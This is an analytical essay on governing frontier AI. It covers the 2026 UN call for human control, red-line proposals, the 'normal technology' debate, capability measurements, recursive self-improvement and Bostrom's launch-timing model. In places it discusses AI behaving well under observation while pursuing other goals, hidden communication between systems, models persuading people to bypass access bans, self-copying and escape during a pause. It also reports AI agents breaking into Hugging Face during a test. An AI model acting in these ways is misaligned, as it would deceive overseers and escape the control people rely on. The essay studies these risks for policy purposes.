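On September 21, 2026, as national leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, 22 leaders agreed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Many reports say 22 countries signed, but the signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

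UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), but it was not a UN resolution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The Romanian outlet DCNews points out in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* that the leaders also did not ask anyone to slow down. The next day, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

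Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories were asking for controls on an industry mainly outside their territory. They have some power over it because the companies want to sell to their citizens. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urges every country to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The scientists in Beijing had also proposed tying access to global markets to safety rules, but the leaders in New York did not propose this.

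Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who had launched the call with Finland's president, hoped that Britain would take up the subject when it led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to do so. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

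1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The Associated Press (2026) reports that Burnham wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. That is almost a year after the deadline in the Global Call, and no country has committed so far. The compact could achieve more than the September call because the G20 includes the United States and China. But the group usually decides by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

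Governments could turn the second and third guardrails into rules fairly easily, by setting a deadline for reporting incidents and giving inspectors a right of access. The fourth is more of a hope. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those details will probably matter more than the wording of the guardrails.

### Turning a principle into a red line

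Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reports that 83% of Americans agreed that humans must remain in control of AI, more than agreed with any other principle in the Declaration. But an inspector could not easily show that a company had broken this principle, because almost any developer could claim that its staff were in control.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight colleagues say a red line should apply everywhere and forbid something well defined and measurable that nearly everyone regards as seriously wrong. They admit that some popular candidates fail this test. For example, "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends describing clearly acceptable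 and clearly unacceptable conduct, then working through cases to narrow the gray area between them.

Control includes understanding a system, correcting it and stopping it. Stopping it is the easiest to observe, so a rule might begin there:

> A developer may not run a frontier model unless a named person on duty can halt every copy within 60 seconds. The developer must keep a register of all copies, and an inspector may order a test without warning.

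The inspector could find this rule broken if a copy was still running after 60 seconds, if a copy was missing from the register, or if the person on duty had no means to stop it. The inspector could establish any of these without deciding what the model was trying to do. OpenAI's Control Room can reportedly halt a model within 35 seconds, so the limit looks achievable.

The sixty-second limit is arbitrary, as speed limits on roads are, but the phrase "every copy" is a larger difficulty. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and the developer cannot stop them. The rule would forbid the open release of frontier models, a practice that some companies and researchers strongly defend. People on both sides of that dispute can accept that humans must remain in control, but they would have to settle the dispute before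 they could accept the rule.

A company could also obey the rule and still lose control. Its staff might not notice that anything was wrong, or a model might cooperate in every test and resist when it mattered. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts who met in London in December 2025 similarly feared that monitoring might miss a system that behaves well under observation while pursuing other goals. They suggested, among other measures, denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and banning hidden communication between systems. Several such rules together would protect people better than one, though the experts also warned that a capable model might get around a ban on access by persuading people to act for it.

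A red line can also forbid either an act, such as a model copying itself, or the ability to perform it. If inspectors find an unauthorized copy, they know that the model copied itself or that someone copied it. Showing that a model cannot copy itself is much harder, because a failed attempt may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. But a ban on the ability would take effect before any copy had escaped, which matters if people could not recover from the first escape.

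### Two meetings at Asilomar

FLI chose Asilomar for its 2017 meeting partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses. Scientists observed the moratorium, and at Asilomar they agreed to replace it for most experiments with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

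In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made rules along these lines for all the research it funded, so a voluntary norm became an enforceable rule within two years. It later relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

The 2017 principles had no comparable effect. One of them asked teams developing AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever all signed the principles and went on to lead competing efforts to build the most capable AI. The principles contained no specific promise that this would have broken.

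The biologists had several advantages. Berg and his colleagues described particular experiments, so scientists could tell whether a colleague was performing one. One agency paid for much of the American work and could withdraw its money. The postponement lasted only months, and few people yet expected to get rich from the technique. More precise wording could make it easier to tell when AI developers were violating a principle, and a law could provide something like the agency's leverage. Neither would remove the commercial pressure, so even well-drafted principles might have done little to restrain the companies after 2017.

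### Whether principles replace action

Critics often complain that such texts let people appear to act. Leaders get credit for their concern, voters relax, and companies cite the principles to argue that a law is unnecessary. Aguirre welcomed the calls made at the UN but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". He wants licenses for AI companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

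Principles replace action only if people would have acted without them. In 2017 hardly any legislator was proposing to regulate superintelligence, so the Asilomar principles displaced very little. The danger is greater now because a House of Commons committee has already proposed a British regulator with the power to halt training, which Parliament could create without waiting for the G20. If the government postpones that decision until it has a compact, the critics will have a good case that principles are replacing action.

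Supporters reply that past bans grew from norms. In 1815, at the Congress of Vienna, eight European powers condemned the slave trade but left each country to decide when to end it. Britain spent the following decades pressing other governments for treaties that let its navy search suspected slave ships, and the Atlantic trade ended in the 1860s. The declaration gave British diplomats something to appeal to, but ending the trade also took naval enforcement and about fifty years. If superintelligence could arrive within a decade, as several company heads expect, a norm that worked this slowly would come too late. The example is also selective, because people remember the declarations that led to laws better than the many that did not.

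AI agents have already crossed a proposed red line. In 2025, Russell and his colleagues included breaking into computer systems on a list of things AI might be forbidden to do, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No government had adopted the line, so there was no agreed response, and OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume training. The breach did make the norm more prominent, since the leaders who signed the September call cited unauthorized access by AI systems as a reason to act. But they did not agree on what must happen after the next such breach, for instance that the developer must stop until an outside inspector has approved the repair.

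## The view that AI is a normal technology, and the dispute over speed

Prohibition, pacing and red lines all assume that governments can make rules for superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think superintelligence is the wrong target for regulation. They set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects will take decades to unfold, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

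They present this as the median outcome they expect and give no probabilities. But if they are right, a law about who may build powerful models would regulate the stage at which AI does little harm and draw attention away from the stages at which it does the most.

### From invention to everyday use

People who predict sudden change usually point to how quickly AI models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better model is only an invention, and that three more stages follow, each of which limits how fast change can happen. Someone has to turn the model into a product (innovation), individuals and firms have to decide to use it (adoption), and society has to adjust as its use spreads (diffusion).

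Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The health-records company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized. Mistakes like this are hard to find in complicated models. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

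Learning by experience is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better driving produces better data, but this has taken more than two decades because developers may not put unsafe cars on public roads just to collect data.

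Even a technology that works can take a long time to raise productivity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who only replaced steam power with electric power gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new ways of organizing work and workers with different training.

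Test scores are therefore a poor guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work calls for judgment that is hard to score. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If so, a regulator who waits for AI to cross such a threshold will see little change when it does.

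### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor foresee a future in which people and organizations still hold most of the power, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. Much of that control comes from safeguards outside the AI system. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, without having to improve the trading programs or even understand them. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* applies the same idea to fraud. A model that drafts a polite email from a bank has no way to determine whether the person asking works for the bank or is a swindler, so it makes more sense to catch the fraud with email filters.

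Narayanan and Kapoor defended this approach in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that jobs would change slowly but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary regulation. They answered that their argument about misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because criminals can use AI to attack a company without having to reorganize a company first. The argument depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on what society does to help the defenders.

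"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts two policies, the first of which is nonproliferation, or restricting who can build or obtain dangerous technology. This has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since its techniques are widely known and openly released models are only months behind the best. To contain a dangerous capability, a government would have to license models, restrict open release and perhaps control what researchers may publish. It would have to keep tightening these rules, and one discovery that made training cheap could still defeat them.

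"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find security flaws far faster than an unaided person. These programs have mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Such measures also work against attackers who do not use AI, and they do not require predicting which model will be dangerous.

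Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the American government has a poor record of providing these. Their own account of diffusion also suggests that defenses will spread slowly. Attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, but a hospital that takes years to adopt useful software will probably take years to adopt better defenses too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan recommends promoting diffusion as well as resilience, which would help. Some delay before release would also help, and he and Kapoor accept that testing models beforehand, if done well, could give defenders more time. Resilience is therefore compatible with a modest form of pacing.

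Resilience is much less useful against a permanent catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to prevent one, which is plausible as long as AI does not improve faster than institutions can respond. Their argument also leaves legislators plenty to do now. As noted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, it does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

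### Doubts about the machines themselves

In July 2026 Persuasion published a reply to Miotti's call for a treaty. Its writer says it is at least as easy to imagine AI saving humanity as destroying it. The same system that could design a deadly virus might design a vaccine against every virus, and a ban would prevent both. This is fair, but it leaves out timing. Someone with a virus can release it at once, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients.

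The writer also argues that intelligence comes in many kinds, so it is not a single quantity in which machines could overtake people. That is a reason to distrust any single score, but a system that could break into computers, copy itself and deceive its operators would be dangerous whatever we called that combination of abilities. On self-improvement, the writer notes that programmers have long used software to produce software, and that nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off. AI's improvement may level off too, but it could do so far above human ability, as it has in chess. The writer still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful new systems, and that requirement would itself be a precondition for using them.

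Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work that led to modern AI, has a more technical objection. He believes that learning to predict text cannot give a machine the understanding of the physical world it would need to reason and plan as people do. In September 2026, he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), where he proposed combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In September 2026, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported.

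Neither LeCun nor Marcus has shown that superintelligence is impossible. LeCun co-founded a company to develop AI that learns how the world works, so he expects progress by a route other than language models. If he is right, people who fear superintelligence may have more time than they think, but tests designed for language models might give little warning of its arrival. People who doubt today's technology can also support regulating it. Marcus, for example, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause.

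### Why slow effects need not mean slow danger

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035. The LessWrong version objects to what they infer from this, arguing that a technology's first effects may arrive gradually even if its later ones are unprecedented.

A more specific reply is that adoption could be very fast in AI research itself. An AI company that builds a better research assistant can use it without having to persuade a hospital or retrain another industry's workers, and a computer can check much of the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better software alone could make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips, so progress would not have to wait for new chip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence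 Explosion*, also from Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the speed of invention is not directly relevant, because the risks and benefits of AI come mainly from deploying it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Hospitals, courts and cautious customers could not have slowed the agents, because OpenAI had not yet offered them the product. However, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and moved to contain them within ten days, and the damage was limited. People manage accidents with normal technologies in the same way, though this may not work against more capable agents.

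Expecting gradual progress does not settle how much danger there is, and some people who expect it are still alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His change of mind is not a measurement of that risk.

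### What the measurements show

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do, timed by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, but since 2024 it has doubled every three or four months, depending on the estimate. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the overall trend remains.

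METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, the horizon would have to double a little over three times to reach tasks that take a person four working weeks. That would take about 13 months at one doubling every four months, and nearly two years at one every seven. Even then, the model would fail half the time, and METR mostly uses software tasks that a computer can score, so the model might not manage a month of an ordinary job.

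The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. From GPT-5 to Astra, it rose about 16 points a year, so the index shows no clear further acceleration.

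A steady rise on this scale is still very rapid progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adding 15 points takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. A shortage of chips, electricity or money could therefore slow progress considerably even if researchers kept having good ideas.

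American firms have adopted AI much more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies' revenue has meanwhile roughly tripled each year, so some customers clearly find the products worth paying for.

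So far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is spreading slowly through most of the economy, even though its capabilities are growing fast, as their critics point out. The two sides still disagree about whether AI research is an exception to this slow spread.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In August 2026, several AI industry leaders claimed that machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This could mean several things. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe that some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI helps improve AI, while others use it only if growth becomes faster than exponential, or only if AI does all the work. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask whether progress would keep speeding up without more people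 or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

AI does more of the work of building AI than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later had coding agents write entire files. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reports that the share of Anthropic's accepted code written by AI rose from single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. By August, AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

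OpenAI says its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days, though Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, but spending doesn't measure how much AI speeds up their work. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

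*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines how much automation could speed up AI research. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. Because AI systems can be copied, automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and years of progress might fit into months.

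InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the researchers give reasons why an intelligence explosion might not happen, including limited hardware, work that resists automation, and diminishing returns. They want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require regular reports on automation, and develop ways to slow or stop the process. LeCun did not contribute to the paper, according to HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

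A million extra researchers would not necessarily produce a million researchers' worth of progress, because they would all need computing power for their experiments and some of the work might still require human judgment. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough. Suppose a new model scores one ECI point more than the last.

1. The better model raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
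2. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, since both have roughly tripled each year.
3. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 of an ECI point.

The loop sustains itself if the original point leads to more than one further point. That requires the percentage in the first step to exceed 1 ÷ 0.065, or about 15.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic engineers' claim that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was doubtful that AI helped engineers work faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to a little over half a point more, so the effect fades. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining progress would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude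 that AI progress has probably not reached that threshold yet.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. The evidence is too crude to exclude this, and Whitfill and Cunningham say in METR's note that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

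Experiments testing AI on AI research give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the previous year's models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a less impressive result on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Competitors had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each for computing, and they made only small contributions. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that the same money spent on human experts would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

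*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps people pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot may help a lot at first, then run out of apples it can reach. Whether the agents' help runs out in the same way depends on how quickly better models learn to do harder tasks, which is also the unknown in the first step of the calculation.

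An acceleration can matter even if it doesn't run to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, but that growth can still be faster than exponential without it. Much depends on the length of each cycle of the feedback loop, which Amodei's proposed waiting period would increase.

### When it might arrive

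Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Clark said in May 2026 that he expected AI to be able to build its own successor fairly soon, and Chan and colleagues gave a similar time frame for automating long research projects. The forecasting site Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI, each defined by a set of tests, and its July 2026 forecasts are below. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI that would outperform nearly all professionals. Hinton estimated in Fortune (2026) when AI might match Albert Einstein.

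| Forecaster | What would count as arrival | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | Automation of most AI research projects that take people months | Within about two years |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a simple conversation test, a language test and a math exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
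| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a long conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Hinton | AI that rivals Einstein | Within about 20 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

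None of these definitions matches superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. The early and late dates could all be right if AI took over AI research in 2028 but needed another 20 years to learn what lawyers and managers do. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think AI may first accelerate in narrow subjects where computers can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. But if Chan and colleagues are right about an intelligence explosion, the gap between automating research and automating everything else could be very short.

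There are reasons to distrust the forecasts at both ends of the table. Clark helps run a company that benefits if people think its products will soon be extraordinary, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Opinion is also divided on the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years of automating most research. In 2025, METR asked a smaller group about a milder event, a tripling of the growth rate of effective compute by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

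### Which predictions have failed, and what would change minds

Skeptics have been wrong most often about what language models would be unable to do. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within a year or so. Models have also kept improving despite the wall Marcus predicted, gaining about 40 points on the ECI since GPT-4, though he can fairly say that today's systems depend heavily on conventional programs to calculate and check their work. AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, but it is no longer modest at the leading AI companies.

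Skeptics have been much more accurate about the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May 2026 that the sudden, widespread loss of office jobs that Amodei had warned of looked unlikely, with unemployment still below 5%. Their claim that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research has also held up so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may already do better.

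People who expect rapid change have also made mistakes. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic put the figure for its own code at more than 80%. His prediction was too early for everyone else, though fairly close for Anthropic, which was unusually eager to use its own product.

The most informative observation would be a company whose models improved faster and faster while its staff and computing power stayed the same. That should worry even people who believe adoption takes decades, because AI that speeds up its own development inside a company does not depend on outside adoption. A research result that AI agents produced alone and specialists accepted would be weaker evidence in the same direction. People who fear an intelligence explosion should become less worried if AI were doing nearly all the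 research at the leading companies and the ECI still rose by only 15 points a year.

Outsiders cannot currently make either observation. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ideally, companies would also randomly vary the staff and computing power they give research teams and compare the results. IFP finds good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but much less evidence about how far this will accelerate progress. It still thinks some preparation is warranted. A law requiring companies to report such figures could win support from both sides, since Narayanan and Kapoor consider reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal and Chan and colleagues want mandatory reporting.

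The reports would have to be frequent, however. If progress became ten times faster, a company that reported every three months could make two and a half years' worth of progress between reports.

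## The view that delay costs too much

Narayanan and Kapoor see little need for preconditions because they expect AI to change the world slowly. Other opponents object to waiting because they expect superintelligence to do enormous good. If it would cure most diseases, people who die of those diseases during a pause are in a sense victims of the pause. Bostrom, whose warnings did much to start the present worry about superintelligence, makes the most careful version of this argument.

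### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a major advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Even with a 97% risk of failure, the average person could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, slightly more than 40, so by this measure any risk below about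 97% is worth taking.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years of life that success is assumed to bring. If success added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. For someone who values each year 3% less than the year before, it would be about 44% even with the 1,400 years. In the model, a tiny chance of an immensely long life can also be worth as much as an ordinary life. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he adds versions in which extra years gradually lose value.

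The more useful versions of the model concern when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. The best delay depends on the risk at the start and on how much of the remaining risk safety work removes each year. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for someone who values all future years equally:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
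|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace. If the work goes quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly advances, waiting achieves little.

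Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it to help them. He would hurry to that point and pause there, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause after AGI becomes available is about nine months.

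This advice depends on the model's worrying assumption that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so developers can build and test the system without danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a more capable system might escape during the pause meant for making it safe. It may also be hard for one company to pause at that point, since Bostrom himself estimates that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months.

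### The break-even point

A rougher calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that superintelligence would end these deaths at once. About 60 million people would then die during a year's delay who would otherwise have lived. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number on average. Among people now alive, a year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 points. This threshold is slightly lower if the launch is already dangerous, because a failed launch would not have saved those 60 million people. If the launch carries a 20% risk of extinction, the threshold is about 0.6 points.

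Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 5%, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point, which is not enough to justify the wait. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay lowers it by two points, and further years of delay remain worthwhile until the risk has fallen a long way. Yet the recommended delay in that case is only eight months in Bostrom's table.

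Bostrom simplifies an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year for everyone. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and have decades to live, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than he assumes. Using the actual death rate of about 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to ten or eleven years. A developer with a 5% risk and the same rate of progress should still launch at once, but the case for hurrying is considerably weaker than his table suggests.

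Delay also harms some people much more than others. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, compared with about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old. Out of self-interest alone, the 80-year-old should accept a year's delay only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points, while the 20-year-old should accept it for a reduction of less than a tenth of a point. Bostrom argues that a government that gives priority to the worst off should move faster, because people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

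### Changing the assumptions

New treatments need trials, factories and hospitals, so even a superintelligence might take years to reduce deaths. This lag hardly affects the break-even point. If cures would arrive ten years after launch, delaying launch by a year would still delay them by a year, and roughly another 60 million people would die in that time. A smaller benefit would affect the break-even point much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, a year's delay would deprive 60 million people of 20 years each, or 1.2 billion years of life in total. Extinction would deprive 8 billion people of 60 years each, or 480 billion. The break-even point would then fall to 1.2 ÷ 480, or 0.25 percentage points.

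In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter fears an outcome other than long life or extinction, a near miss in which powerful people align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude. If more time would make that outcome less likely, Bostrom's model leaves out a further reason to wait.

If safety research stalls, a temporary delay makes no sense in the model. The risk next year will be the same as today, so either it is low enough to launch now or people should never launch. A conditional ban would in practice mean never launching. This is a serious drawback, though supporters can reply that research stalled for five years may recover in the sixth.

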